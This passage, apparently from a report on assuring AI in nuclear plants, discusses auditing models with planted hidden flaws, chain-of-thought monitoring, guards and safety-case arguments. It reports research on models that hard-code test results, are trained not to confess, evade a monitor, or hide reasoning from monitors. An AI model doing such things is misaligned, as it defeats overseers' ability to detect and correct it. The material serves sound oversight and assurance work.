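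Tools that used the model's internals did worse. On the models that were easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but on the hardest models they lowered it by almost four percentage points. With one tool, which adjusted the activations to make the model more honest, the overall success rate fell to 22.3%, partly because the adjusted models produced false confessions of misbehaviour that misled the agent.

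Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on average, but they helped a great deal with one model that was biased against AI regulation. The agent discovered this bias in only 1 of 16 runs without help, and in 8 with the autoencoder, after seeing active features related to regulation and criticism of government. But two of the conversational tools revealed it in 15 of 16 runs.

In other cases, the autoencoder showed relevant evidence that the agent didn't use. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent asked only generic questions about puzzles. A better agent might have made the connection. The researchers used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that newer ones have surpassed, and they expect stronger agents to close some of this gap.

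### What access to internals could reveal about training

These results don't justify giving assessors less access. An assessor who has the weights can use every conversational method as well as the internal ones, and can be sure which version they are examining. The internal methods also sometimes reveal how a developer trained the model, information that a closed process withholds. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an experiment in which an AI agent compared a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. The agent identified the subject of the fine-tuning data significantly more accurately than agents that could only question the model.

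If a supplier fine-tunes an open model, a nuclear operator can obtain the original and compare the two. The comparison might contradict a supplier's claim to have trained it only on maintenance manuals.

A conversational method can sometimes reveal the training data too. One of the 56 models gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. When the auditing tool made this model write the user's side of a conversation, the model wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic, because its training examples had contained such users. The agent followed this up and identified the behaviour in 14 of 16 runs, whereas none of the internal tools helped.

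Both methods recover the general subject of a small, recent stage of training, but they don't come close to reconstructing the contents of pretraining, the stage a reviewer knows least about.

### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many language models write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. An operator can read it without special tools if the developer makes it available. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommended monitoring this text for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but warned that the method misses some misbehaviour and that future models' chains of thought might not remain readable. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) asks whether a chain of thought demonstrates the rationale for a decision or only makes the model's work easier to trace.

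Written reasoning is good evidence only if the model needs to write to solve the problem and can't easily choose what to leave out. In March 2026 the second condition seemed to hold, as the title of OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* indicates. By December the outlook was worse, with AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finding that several properties monitors depend on are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some have weakened faster than AISI expected.

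*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site ifeng, reports AISI's finding that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. For models tested earlier, the limit was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving out specified content when researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures for how often models leave content out without being told to.

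The trend will probably continue. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that as pretraining makes models better at predicting text, they also get better at reasoning without writing it out. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can give models more control over what they write. A developer can't easily avoid all three kinds of training without giving up much of what makes its models more capable.

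An extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its answer may be a partial remedy. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) reports trying this on three models whose written reasoning had become less useful to monitors, including one that had learned in training to evade a monitor. Monitoring improved in all three. An operator who relied on this remedy would need to know that the developer had applied it properly, and would therefore need more evidence about how the model was made.

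AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or requires a lot of reasoning. Most questions from maintenance staff need much less than 40 minutes of thought, so a sensible-looking explanation is weak evidence of how a model reached its answer. An explanation that refers to the wrong valve is still a good reason to reject the answer.

### How reliable would an internal examination have to be?

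ONR's rule is that new and unproven techniques need an especially comprehensive demonstration, and this clearly applies to interpretability and the monitoring of written reasoning. AISI acknowledges in its *Technical primer* (2026) that the "efficacy and limits" of many monitoring techniques "are poorly understood". A useful demonstration would have to include error rates, and the AuditBench results show what those rates imply.

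The earlier example assumed that a system with hidden failures would fail on 1 demand in 100. An assessor who saw a 5% chance of hidden failures had to reduce it to about 0.8% to support a claim of 1 failure in 10,000 demands. Now suppose that an audit finds nothing, and that it never raises a false alarm on a sound model.

| Share of hidden flaws that the audit finds | Remaining suspicion after a clean audit |
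| --- | --- |
| 22% (average over all tools on the hardest AuditBench models) | 3.9% |
| 58% (the best tool, over all models) | 2.2% |
| 85% | 0.8% |

The best tool therefore reduces the suspicion by a little more than half. Repeating the audit reduces it further, but by less than if each attempt had an independent chance of success, because repeated audits mostly find the same easy flaws. Using ordinary conversation, the AuditBench agent found one behaviour, a strong concern for animal welfare, in 60 of 64 runs, and another, agreeing with users who were wrong, in only 17. Changing the method helps more. When the agent also had transcripts from an automated testing tool called Petri, it found the second behaviour in 41 runs, although it found the first in only 37.

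AuditBench doesn't measure false alarms on models without flaws, because every model in it had a planted flaw. An auditor that always reports something suspicious would find many flaws but be of little use to an operator.

It is also uncertain how closely planted flaws resemble natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that theirs may be easier to find, because fine-tuning on one behaviour changes a small and readable part of the network, while flaws that arise during ordinary training may be more spread out. But they also trained their models not to confess, which may make the flaws harder to find than in a model that has simply learned to misread one type of gauge. The method of planting matters too. For the same 14 behaviours, the average success rate across all the tools was 51.3% on the easiest kind of model and 22.2% on the hardest.

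A developer or supplier could produce better evidence for a particular use. It could plant realistic flaws in copies of the model the operator wants, such as a tendency to skip a precaution for one type of valve, and mix in some unaltered copies to measure false alarms. If independent auditors found all of 19 different planted flaws, this would show with 95% confidence that they miss at most about 15% of flaws of that kind. No published audit of a language model comes close to this, and the result would apply only to flaws similar to the planted ones.

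For now, only formal verification can establish that a failure is absent, and it works only for small networks and properties that someone has specified. Examining a large model's internals can reveal a reason to reject it, but finding no problems doesn't yet show that the model is free of serious flaws. Even for conventional systems, ONR tells inspectors to reject any claim that diagnostic software finds 100% of hardware faults.

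## Can something simpler check what the AI does?

If nobody can show that a model is free of serious flaws, an operator can design the plant so that any such flaws do little harm. A simpler conventional component, called a guard, blocks anything dangerous the AI does. The main claim in the safety case is then about the guard. Engineers can specify a small guard program completely, read every line of it, and run enough failure-free tests to support a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 1 in 1,000. A guard can therefore satisfy both legs of ONR's scheme, even if the AI can't.

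Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) make the general case for this arrangement in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. Engineers normally rely on a critical component only when they understand almost everything about its behaviour, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for machine learning. They would therefore trust the AI as little as possible and surround it with layers of simpler systems that guard against its failures. Their main reservation is that many of these guards would themselves need AI to perceive their surroundings, as a self-driving car's guard would to recognise other vehicles. Plant engineers often have an easier job, because a pressure gauge or thermometer can detect many of the conditions they worry about.

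### Hard limits, trips and safe states

Control engineers developed such arrangements for other controllers that were hard to verify. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI advice to industrial plants, describes one family of these designs, called Simplex.

1. An advanced controller runs the plant.
2. A trusted decision module checks that the plant is still in a condition from which a simpler fallback controller could keep it safe.
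3. If the plant is about to leave that condition, the module hands control to the fallback, which engineers have already verified.

A version called Black-Box Simplex needs no access to the advanced controller's internals, so it would suit an AI whose developer shares nothing.

Suppose an AI controls the flow of liquid into a storage tank that overflows at 5 metres. The guard is a level gauge connected to a valve that can shut off the flow. The level can rise by at most 2 centimetres a second, the valve takes 15 seconds to close, and the gauge may be wrong by 10 centimetres. The liquid can therefore rise another 30 centimetres after the guard acts, so the guard has to act when the gauge reads

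5 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 4.6 metres

The engineer who calculates this doesn't need to know anything about the AI, because the calculation assumes the worst the AI can do, which is to leave the inlet fully open. The width of the pipe sets a hard limit on the flow. The gauge and valve form a trip system, which automatically stops a process when a reading crosses a threshold. The closed inlet is the safe state, provided nothing else in the plant depends on the flow.

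Sometimes a hard limit is enough by itself. If every output the AI can produce is harmless, nobody has to detect its mistakes. Adelard gives two examples: software that caps an output at a maximum value, and a valve that physically can't open beyond a certain flow. This works best for simple outputs. When an AI adjusts several settings at once, the operator has to show that every combination is safe, not just each setting on its own.

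In most systems some outputs are dangerous, so the operator also needs monitors. Adelard distinguishes them by what they measure.

| What the monitor checks | What it can detect | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The AI's inputs | Conditions outside those the AI was built for | Those conditions may be hard to define, and a monitor that learns them from the training data may share the AI's faults |
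| The AI's internal state | Signs that the AI is uncertain | The monitor is usually part of the AI or depends on it |
| The AI's outputs | Values outside a range known to be safe | It accepts wrong values inside the range |

For the second kind, Adelard warns against treating an AI's "confidence value" as a probability or using it in a reliability calculation. It also advises against relying heavily on monitors to recognise unfamiliar inputs. Changing the plant is sometimes easier than building such a monitor. For example, a program may struggle to judge whether a photograph is too dark for an AI to interpret, in which case an electrician can install more lamps and a light meter.

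Monitors are attractive when an AI's development is closed because they produce evidence while the AI is running. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) describes them as a form of certification in operation, which moves some of the work of assuring the AI out of the design stage. The monitor's own design still has to be sound before anyone relies on it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) makes the more modest claim that a monitor limits how much of the system has to be highly trusted.

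### Assuming that the AI will fail

In 2023, British regulators and operators discussed guards in the pilot that preceded the 2026 sandbox on welds and waste. ONR and the Environment Agency's *Regulators’ Pioneer Fund (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology)* reports on two mock cases. In one, an AI helped find structural defects in a plant. In the other, it controlled or supervised robot arms in a glovebox, a sealed container for handling radioactive material.

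The participants did not think anyone could yet put a number on the reliability of an AI component, and worried that trying to would encourage the wrong behaviour. Where a failure would have significant consequences, they advised users to assume the AI fails, by setting its probability of failure to 1. They intended this as a cautious rule until someone develops a way to measure the uncertainty. The findings are not a formal regulatory position.

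The rule weakens an operator's safety claim less than it might seem to. Suppose that a pump overheats once a year, and that both an AI and a conventional trip system with a pfd of 1 in 1,000 can stop it. If the operator could claim that the AI catches nine cases in ten, independently of the trip system, both would fail together once in 10,000 years. Under the rule, which sets the AI's probability of failure to 1, the figure is once in 1,000 years. The claim is ten times weaker, but the operator does not have to justify even a 1 in 10 probability of failure for the AI. If the AI does catch some cases, the plant is safer than the operator claims in the safety case.

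For the glovebox, the main suggestion was to build a container strong enough to withstand any force the robot arm could exert in a fault. Nobody would then have to predict what the AI might do with the arm. Other options were to use a weaker arm, or to have a conventional system check each movement separately. ONR and the Environment Agency acknowledge that some of these controls could be difficult to add to an existing plant.

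They also want the system to enter a safe state automatically after a failure and give the operator enough time to make an informed decision. Separate monitors should look for gradual changes in the AI's behaviour, including by tracking indirect signs. For example, if a robot starts producing more radioactive waste than expected, it may be working badly even though each movement is within limits.

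A European rule for conventional computers follows similar reasoning. The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association publishes safety "reference levels" for existing reactors, and ONR quotes level E10.10, which covers computers in reactor protection systems. If the operator can't show with high confidence that such a computer has the necessary integrity, the operator must provide a diverse means of protection, meaning one that works in a different way.

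But E10.10 requires a backup in addition to best practice in hardware and software, a fully documented and reviewed development process, and assessment by independent experts. An operator who puts an opaque AI inside the protection system would still have to give the regulator the missing production evidence, however good the backup was. The operator would do better to keep the AI out of the protection system, for instance by using it to control the plant within limits that conventional protection enforces.

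### A guard that is blind to some errors

Suppose an AI controller makes ten dangerous errors a year, and the guard has a probability of failure on demand of 0.001. On average, 10 × 0.001 = 0.01 errors a year get past the guard, or one a century. This assumes that the guard can detect every type of error.

Now suppose that the AI and the guard use the same temperature sensor. If the sensor sticks at a normal reading, the AI may overheat the plant because the temperature seems fine, and the guard won't act for the same reason. Let b be the share of dangerous errors that the guard can't detect. The number that get past it each year is

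10 × [b + (1 − b) × 0.001]

| Share of errors the guard is blind to | Errors that get past it each year | Roughly one every |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.01 | 100 years |
| 0.1% | 0.02 | 50 years |
| 1% | 0.11 | 9 years |
| 5% | 0.51 | 2 years |

A blind spot of 5% makes the result about fifty times worse. Improving the guard's pfd tenfold, to 1 in 10,000, would then only reduce the figure from 0.51 to 0.50. The money would be better spent on a separate sensor. Even that may not be enough if both sensors are the same model. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software warns that using one type of smart sensor for both control and protection introduces common software.

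The figure of ten errors a year is also an assumption, and nobody could justify it for a real AI. An operator could cap the number of errors by taking the AI out of service once the guard has intervened ten times in a year. But the guard doesn't count the errors it can't detect. With a 5% blind spot, an average of about half an error would already have got through by the tenth intervention.

The guard's pfd applies only to the kinds of demand its testers expected, and an AI might make different ones. Adelard notes that AI outputs can be very sensitive to noise and may oscillate when a signal is almost constant. If engineers tested a valve on the occasional slow rise in level, their results may be a poor guide to how it performs when an AI makes it open and close every few seconds. The operator therefore has to include the AI's possible behaviour in the guard's operational profile, or limit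 how fast the AI can change its commands.

### Adelard's stages of deployment

Adelard's route map, written for ONR in March 2026, arranges possible uses of AI by how well the rest of the plant can contain the AI's failures. It recommends starting with the simpler and less critical uses.

| Stage | Examples | What the safety case relies on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimal safety risk | Predicting maintenance, drawing attention to alarms, a chat assistant for operators | The AI can't interfere with safety functions |
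| Some safety risk, which the surrounding system can bound | A controller with hard limits, or an AI trip function with a conventional or human backup | Guards and monitors are very likely to stop a failure from causing harm |
| Some safety risk, which is hard to bound | An autonomous neural network whose decisions a decision tree or set of rules can veto | Failures have tolerable consequences, for example because there is a safe state |
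| Safety-critical, under tight constraints | An AI that can act only under effective human supervision | The benefits justify the remaining risk, and the AI is easy enough to understand and verify |

Adelard describes three research phases and places the nuclear industry at the start of the first. It expects regulators to accept the first low-integrity systems in the second phase, which it puts at one to five years. It expects general AI tools to become justifiable only in the third, which it puts at three to ten years, though it says these times depend on demand and the speed of research. Many developers will have replaced their current models several times by then, so a regulator would probably do better to approve a type of guard than a particular model.

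The route map also grades risk by whether anyone would notice a failure.

| | No effect on safety functions | Minor effect | Significant effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detectable failures | Low | Low | Medium |
| Undetectable failures | Low | Medium | High |

A failure is "detectable" if, at the time or soon afterwards, a conventional monitor would easily pick it up or it would be obvious to a person. "Undetectable" failures include plausible but wrong outputs, which may go unnoticed until they affect other plant systems. The table leaves out how often failures happen because, as Adelard says, this may be hard to determine for AI.

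Where a failure could affect safety, making it detectable lowers the risk by one grade. An operator can therefore improve a proposal by choosing a task where mistakes are detectable, without improving the AI. The same AI can belong in both rows. In the weld inspection planned in the 2026 sandbox, a radiographer would soon notice a false alarm but might never look at a film that the model had wrongly cleared.

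The "no effect" column needs caution. Adelard points out that even an AI with no safety role can increase risk if frequent false alarms put operators or other systems under stress. An assistant that only provides information could still mislead someone making a critical decision. An operator who claims "no effect" has to prove it, and showing that no wire connects the AI to the trip system isn't enough.

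### RegLab's monitoring case

The Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), an intergovernmental body within the OECD, coordinates a series of regulatory sandboxes called RegLab. About 30 regulators, operators, vendors and technologists met in Toronto in October 2025 for the first one, according to NEA's *AI in nuclear operations*. They worked through a mock safety case for an AI that looks for anomalies in a plant's data in real time, a use near the boundary between monitoring a plant and affecting its safety.

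If the AI only looks for anomalies and staff continue their usual checks, a miss leaves the plant no worse off than before. But *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that participants also considered using the AI's output to justify running the plant closer to its operating limits. A miss would then matter much more. Suppose a component must stay below 350°C and the operator has always kept it at 330°C. If the operator raises that to 340°C because the AI should give early warning of trouble, the margin when the AI misses a problem is 10°C instead of 20°C.

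For this kind of use, participants wanted diverse and redundant barriers. Rules or physics models could corroborate the AI's output, or the AI could supplement a main conventional analysis. They also suggested tight boundaries to keep the AI within the conditions it was trained on. NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* says that explainability alone is not enough where the safety implications are high, and that defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection, remains foundational.

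A physics model covers only the faults that engineers thought to include, but one reason to install the AI is to find others. If every AI alarm needed confirmation from the physics model, the operator would miss those other faults. It would make more sense to let the AI raise an alarm by itself, but require conventional confirmation before anyone uses its output to reduce a margin.

RegLab's case was hypothetical, so it shows what regulators and operators would ask for, not whether a real system could provide it. Nuclear News says the participants still considered technical justification a challenge. NEA lists several subjects that need further guidance, including the practical boundaries for AI and ways to manage the remaining risk through defence in depth.

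### Checking the output before anyone uses it

Engineers can spend weeks checking a design, program or plan produced by an AI before it is used, whereas a guard in a running plant may have only seconds to act. Adelard suggests modelling an AI-generated design, or testing a planned sequence of actions on a "digital twin", a simulation of the plant. The AI explores a huge number of possibilities, and engineers use conventional methods to decide which are acceptable. Adelard argues that even a very high failure rate may then be tolerable, because the AI needs to produce only one good design.

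Whether something simpler can check the AI's designs depends on how many bad ones it lets through. Suppose the check passes every good design and 1 in 1,000 bad ones. If 1 in 50 of the AI's designs is good, then out of 50,000 designs, 1,000 good ones and 49 bad ones pass, so about 5% of the accepted designs are bad. If only 1 in 5,000 is good, 10 good designs and about 50 bad ones pass, so most of the accepted designs are bad. The check therefore has to let through fewer bad designs when the AI is less reliable.

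Mathematics has some of the best checkers. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. It rejects a proof that depends on (x − 1)² = x² + 2x + 1, where the middle term has the wrong sign, however convincing the rest is.

In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. About 45% came with proof code that a computer could check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reports in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026). A mathematician can accept a result with a checked proof without knowing how OpenAI trained the model. Someone has to read the arguments for the other results, and may miss a similar error.

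A checked proof establishes only the statement that someone wrote down. Suppose engineers ask an AI for a program that shuts down a reactor when the average of three pressure readings exceeds 165 bar. The AI supplies the program and a correct proof that it always does this. One day a sensor fails and reads zero while the other two read 170. The average is 113, so the reactor keeps running. The proof is still correct, but the engineers should have specified the middle reading instead of the average.

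This is an old problem with specifications, and AI neither causes nor solves it. Independent engineers can analyse AI-written code in ways that don't work on a neural network's weights. If the AI is used only for design and only the checked program goes into the plant, the operator can build both legs of the case around that program. For a general model with unknown training data, this is probably the best route to a contribution above the lowest level of reliability.

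The AI then becomes a software tool, like a compiler, which translates a program into instructions for the machine. ONR expects dutyholders to "qualify" such tools by showing that they are fit for their use. The evidence needed depends on the tool's impact on the final software and on how likely other tools or processes are to detect the faults it introduces. ONR doesn't explicitly apply this rule to AI, but by the same reasoning, an AI whose code is thoroughly checked needs less qualification, and the checking tools need more.

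Qualification covers only one version of a tool, and ONR wants an impact analysis whenever the tool changes. If a dutyholder recompiles a program with a new compiler version, it needs to retest all the software unless it can show that the machine code is the same. A language model can write different code each time, even without an update. The operator should therefore keep the code it has checked and treat any newly generated code as a new program.

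The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software already asks for caution with tools that generate code from engineers' diagrams. It recommends further testing, inspection or static analysis to find errors of meaning, and warns that faults introduced by tools can cause several systems to fail together. If one AI wrote the programs for both a primary protection system and its backup, both could contain the same misunderstanding. The risk is similar if one model writes a program and its tests. Adelard expects ordinary commercial products to contain more and more code written by language models, so an operator might unknowingly buy two apparently different devices with parts written by the same model.

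### When stopping is not safe

A guard that stops a process is useful only if stopping is safe. Closing the inlet to a storage tank is usually safe, but a nuclear reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, so its cooling has to continue. If an AI controls the cooling pumps, switching them off when it misbehaves could be worse than leaving it in charge.

Another system could take over from the AI. Adelard thinks a conventional replacement is unlikely to be available, because if one could do the AI's job, the operator would already have installed it. A person would then have to take over. This seems too pessimistic for many control tasks, where the fallback can perform worse than the AI and still be safe. For example, running the pumps at full speed wastes electricity but keeps the fuel cool. A more delicate process may have no such crude alternative, and handing over to a person works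 only if they have time to understand what has happened.

An AI that plans long sequences of actions is harder to guard because each step may look harmless on its own. It might take a backup pump out of service in the morning and drain the main cooling loop that afternoon. A monitor that can't check the whole plan can only react once the plant is approaching an unsafe state. Adelard therefore recommends that regulators start with AI that controls only a little, such as a single valve, before considering full autonomy.

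### People as guards

A conventional guard can test whether a temperature is within range, but not whether a paragraph of advice about a faulty pump is right. Making the AI state its advice in a form that rules can check partly solves this problem. In *ADMITBench*, a language model proposes an action in a structured record, and an independent evaluator decides whether the action is eligible and, if it isn't, explains the first check it failed. The framework is for evaluating models and is not a certified protection system, but a plant could use similar rules to reject an instruction to open two valves that must never be open together. These rules could still miss an instruction to close the wrong valve, because doing so may not break any of them.

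The remaining check is the person who receives the AI's advice. Adelard describes three levels of human oversight: the AI acts only when a person asks it to, a person approves its key decisions, or a person supervises it and steps in when necessary. Adelard considers the second level the most realistic for nuclear use, and the first an option for more critical applications or for introducing a new system.

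People are unreliable guards, partly because their performance depends on the AI's. Suppose an assistant gives wrong advice 1 time in 100, and staff catch nine in ten of these errors. They then act on wrong advice 1 time in 1,000. Now suppose the developer reduces the assistant's error rate to 1 in 500. Because staff rarely find a mistake, they check less carefully and catch only half of the errors. They still act on wrong advice 1 time in 1,000, so the plant is no safer, even though the assistant makes one-fifth as many errors.

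Adelard calls overreliance a widely recognised problem and gives several causes. Users may assume that the AI considered everything they know, or that it handles unusual cases as well as routine ones. They may doubt their own ability to do a complex task. They may also keep trusting a system that was reliable before conditions in the plant changed. Staff can also trust the AI too little, and ignore a real alarm after dealing with many false ones.

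Asking the AI for its reasons may not help, since an explanation is useful only if it is correct and the operator can understand it. Adelard doesn't think current "explainable" AI meets this standard. Operators need another source of information, and the time and knowledge to use it. These needs can conflict with the business case for the AI, because a company may be installing it to work faster or employ less skilled staff, as Adelard notes. RegLab's participants were also concerned that staff would lose skills. If a safety case relies on the operator as a guard, it should show that the operator can still do the task without the AI.

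Participants in the 2023 pilot wanted users to begin with "a spirit of distrust" and to challenge the AI where appropriate. They also recognised that an operator might eventually have to justify overruling it, which would discourage challenges. Kraev (2024), in *Nuclear Regulators Call For ‘Right Balance Of Trust’ With Human Operators*, reports that British, American and Canadian regulators have called for "the right balance of trust" between operators and AI. That aim is sensible, but it doesn't provide a safety case with an estimate of how many errors an operator will catch. Planting known errors in an assistant's advice during simulator training could measure this, though trainees who expect such errors would probably catch more than they would in ordinary work.

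### Guards that are too tight

The safest guard would prevent the AI from doing anything, so a practical guard has to compromise. It must keep the AI within a region that is both safe for the plant and suitable for the AI. Adelard mentions the extreme option of letting an AI respond only to inputs it has already been tested on. This would remove much of the reason for using AI, which is its ability to handle untested cases.

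In the tank example, the guard acts at 4.6 metres. If the AI saves money only by keeping the level at 4.8 metres, the guard will keep stopping it. The engineers could install a narrower pipe that halves the maximum rate of rise and a faster valve that closes in 5 seconds. The liquid would then rise at most 5 centimetres after the guard acted, so the engineers could raise the threshold to 4.85 metres. The AI could then work at 4.8 metres, but so could a conventional controller that was steady enough.

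British operators have to reduce risks to as low as reasonably practicable, so they must justify choosing the AI over the alternatives. Adelard points out that if every permitted output is safe, even a random number generator could replace the AI without creating an immediate hazard. The operator therefore has to show that the AI performs better than a conventional controller within the same limits. The operator could do this by trialling the AI alongside the existing controller.

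## Should the two legs be kept or replaced by another kind of argument?

Audits, tests and guards each supply part of what ONR asks for, but no combination of them yet gives a general model a sound production leg. People disagree about whether the model or the two-leg scheme is to blame. Regulators mostly want to keep the scheme, but Adelard has asked ONR to consider replacing it with a set of specific claims about the system. Critics such as Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in safety-critical software, would keep general models out of safety-critical roles altogether. Another idea is to license an AI through examination and supervised practice, as plants and regulators do for reactor operators.

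### Keeping the scheme

In May 2026 ONR reported that Britain's "outcome-focused" framework, in which the regulator sets the result and the dutyholder proposes how to achieve it, was "well-suited" to AI. This was an informal finding of the sandbox on image-reading models. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software goes further by applying its existing positions to machine learning in general.

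The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) takes much the same view. In June 2023 it began reviewing its regulations and more than 500 guides to see whether they were adequate for AI. It reported in October 2024 that they were generally sufficient, although some areas might need clarification or further guidance. The NRC is now working with French and German bodies on language-processing tools that regulators would use themselves, for example to classify reports of past events, but that work doesn't cover AI that helps to run a plant.

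These findings answer a fairly easy question, because a rule that requires good production can apply to any technology. It "accommodates" a language model even if an inspector would use it to reject one. Keeping the scheme still has an advantage, because a dutyholder with no production evidence has to admit this under a separate heading and can't hide the gap behind a large volume of test results.

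The task force is less attached to separate legs than its position on AI might suggest. A licensee may show that it followed agreed rules, that the system has the properties safety requires, or some of each. The task force warns that compliance with standards often fails to show convincingly that a system is safe enough for its use. Several kinds of evidence can also fail to show this if they are not connected to one another. For example, a supplier may pass an audit of its coding practices and its product may pass accuracy tests, yet neither result shows that the product responds fast enough.

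### Claims in place of techniques

One remedy is to state exactly what each piece of evidence is meant to show. Engineers call this approach claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that people can agree is true or false, such as "the valve closes within 15 seconds". Evidence consists of facts that everyone involved accepts without further proof, such as a log of timed closures. The argument is the reason the evidence is enough to support the claim. Engineers break large claims into smaller ones until each rests on evidence. They also look for "defeaters", reasons a claim might be false or its support inadequate.

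In 2021, and again in March 2026, Adelard suggested that ONR consider replacing the two legs with finer claims of this kind, tied to properties of the system. These claims would supply the rationale that Adelard found missing from lists of techniques. A standard may be good policy because systems built to it are better on average, but an assessor has to judge one particular system. For instance, writing two versions of a program differently makes the pair more reliable on average, but someone still has to find out how much it helped a particular pair.

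ONR demands an unambiguous, comprehensive and verified specification. An AI that looks for weld defects is specified mostly by its labelled films, so the requirement could become the claim that *the labelled films correctly define what the model must report for the welds this plant will inspect*. The table gives an illustrative breakdown of this claim, partly based on Adelard's principles for managing data.

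| Smaller claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At most 1 film in 100 has the wrong label | Radiographers who did not label the films check 299 at random and find no errors, which gives 95% confidence | All the radiographers overlook the same kind of faint crack |
| The films resemble those from the plant | A comparison of weld thickness, material and film darkness with the plant's records | The plant changes its X-ray equipment |
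| The films include enough rare but dangerous defects | A count for each type of defect in the hazard analysis, with an agreed minimum | The hazard analysis missed a type of defect |
| No weld appears in both the training and test films | A comparison of weld numbers and image files | Someone recorded one weld under two numbers |

An assessor can now see why each item matters and what might undermine it. To address the worry about faint cracks, the operator could cut open a sample of welds and see what the radiographers missed, which an audit of the labelling procedure would not reveal. The operator can also produce much of the evidence itself, which would help if the supplier had lost its records.

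But the supplier still has to hand over the films. If it refuses, the operator can't support any row of the table. The operator could still use tests to support a different claim, that the model finds nine in ten serious defects in films from the plant, but those tests already count towards the independent leg.

For a language model, even the main claim is hard to write, because its pretraining text defines no such task. Adelard recognises that this kind of difficulty may arise, and wants researchers to turn general principles for AI, such as transparency and human oversight, into claims and subclaims and to identify where enough evidence would be hard to obtain.

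### How frontier AI safety cases work

AI researchers have already tried this approach on the most capable general models. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways to argue that a model is safe to release. A developer can argue that the model can't cause a given harm, that controls would stop it from doing so, or that it can be trusted not to. As models become more capable, developers will probably find the first argument harder to make.

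A nuclear operator wants the AI for its capabilities, so an argument from inability is of little use to it. The operator would have to argue from controls, which include guards, or from trustworthiness. An argument from trustworthiness depends much more on how the developer trained the model than an argument from controls does.

Barrett and colleagues examined part of a published template for an inability argument about cyberattacks. Its main claim is that deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. This rests on two smaller claims: that the system would not make attackers better at conventional attacks, and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack. One of the claims supporting the latter is that the developer would detect a new kind of attack and take the system offline within seven days. For that to be true,

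- monitoring must detect every new kind of attack within one day
- the developer must update the safety case within five days of detecting one
- the developer must take the system offline within one day of the main claim becoming false.

Each of these has its own evidence and a "side-claim", which states the conditions under which the evidence counts. Another side-claim covers the step that joins them, making seven components. Barrett and colleagues gave every component an illustrative probability, including 60%, 90% and 80% for the three pieces of evidence. If the components are independent, multiplying their probabilities gives only about 20% confidence in the seven-day claim. A more cautious method adds up the doubts instead, which here came to more than 100% and left no confidence in the claim.

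To reach 95% by multiplication, each of the seven components needs a confidence p such that

p^7 = 0.95

which gives a p of about 99.3%. An argument with 50 such components would need about 99.9% for each. Barrett and colleagues thought it would be extremely difficult to justify even 99.3% for any claim in the fragment, given how poorly anyone understands frontier AI. They also noticed that adding a relevant but slightly uncertain claim always lowers the result, so a more thorough safety case can look worse than a careless one.

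It was also unclear where the probabilities should come from. Barrett and colleagues suggested having language models play a panel of experts, because others could repeat the exercise more easily than one with human experts. An assessor who distrusts a model because its pretraining is undisclosed may not find such a panel reassuring.

The trial used a template and invented probabilities, so the 20% is not an estimate of any real system's safety. Barrett and colleagues still recommend assessing confidence this way, mainly because producing the numbers can improve the safety case.

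### Putting figures on an argument

Multiplication assumes that every claim has to hold. Bloomfield and Rushby's *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025) shows that the right calculation depends on how the claims relate to each other. Bloomfield and Rushby had proposed the two methods that Barrett and colleagues used, but no longer recommend either for general use. The table gives an example with three claims that assessors believe with 90%, 85% and 80% confidence.

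| How the claims relate | Calculation | Confidence in the claim they support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All must hold, and nobody knows how their failures are linked | 1 − (0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20) | At least 55% |
| All must hold, and they are independent | 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 | 61% |
| Each covers an equal share of the risk, such as a different hazard | (0.90 + 0.85 + 0.80) / 3 | 85% |
| Each supports the same conclusion, but the weaker ones add nothing new | The highest of the three | 90% |
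| Each supports the same conclusion in an independent way | 1 − (0.10 × 0.15 × 0.20) | 99.7% |

An assessor should therefore spend more time on how the claims relate than on whether confidence in one of them should be 85% or 87%. Bloomfield and Rushby also re-examined the seven-day example and concluded that multiplication was correct there, because each step depends on the one before. The new method does not help that argument, which needs better evidence.

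The bottom row is the one an operator would like to use for production evidence and independent checks. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example with two kinds of check. Testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and static analysis gives 90%. If the two are independent, the remaining doubt is

0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005

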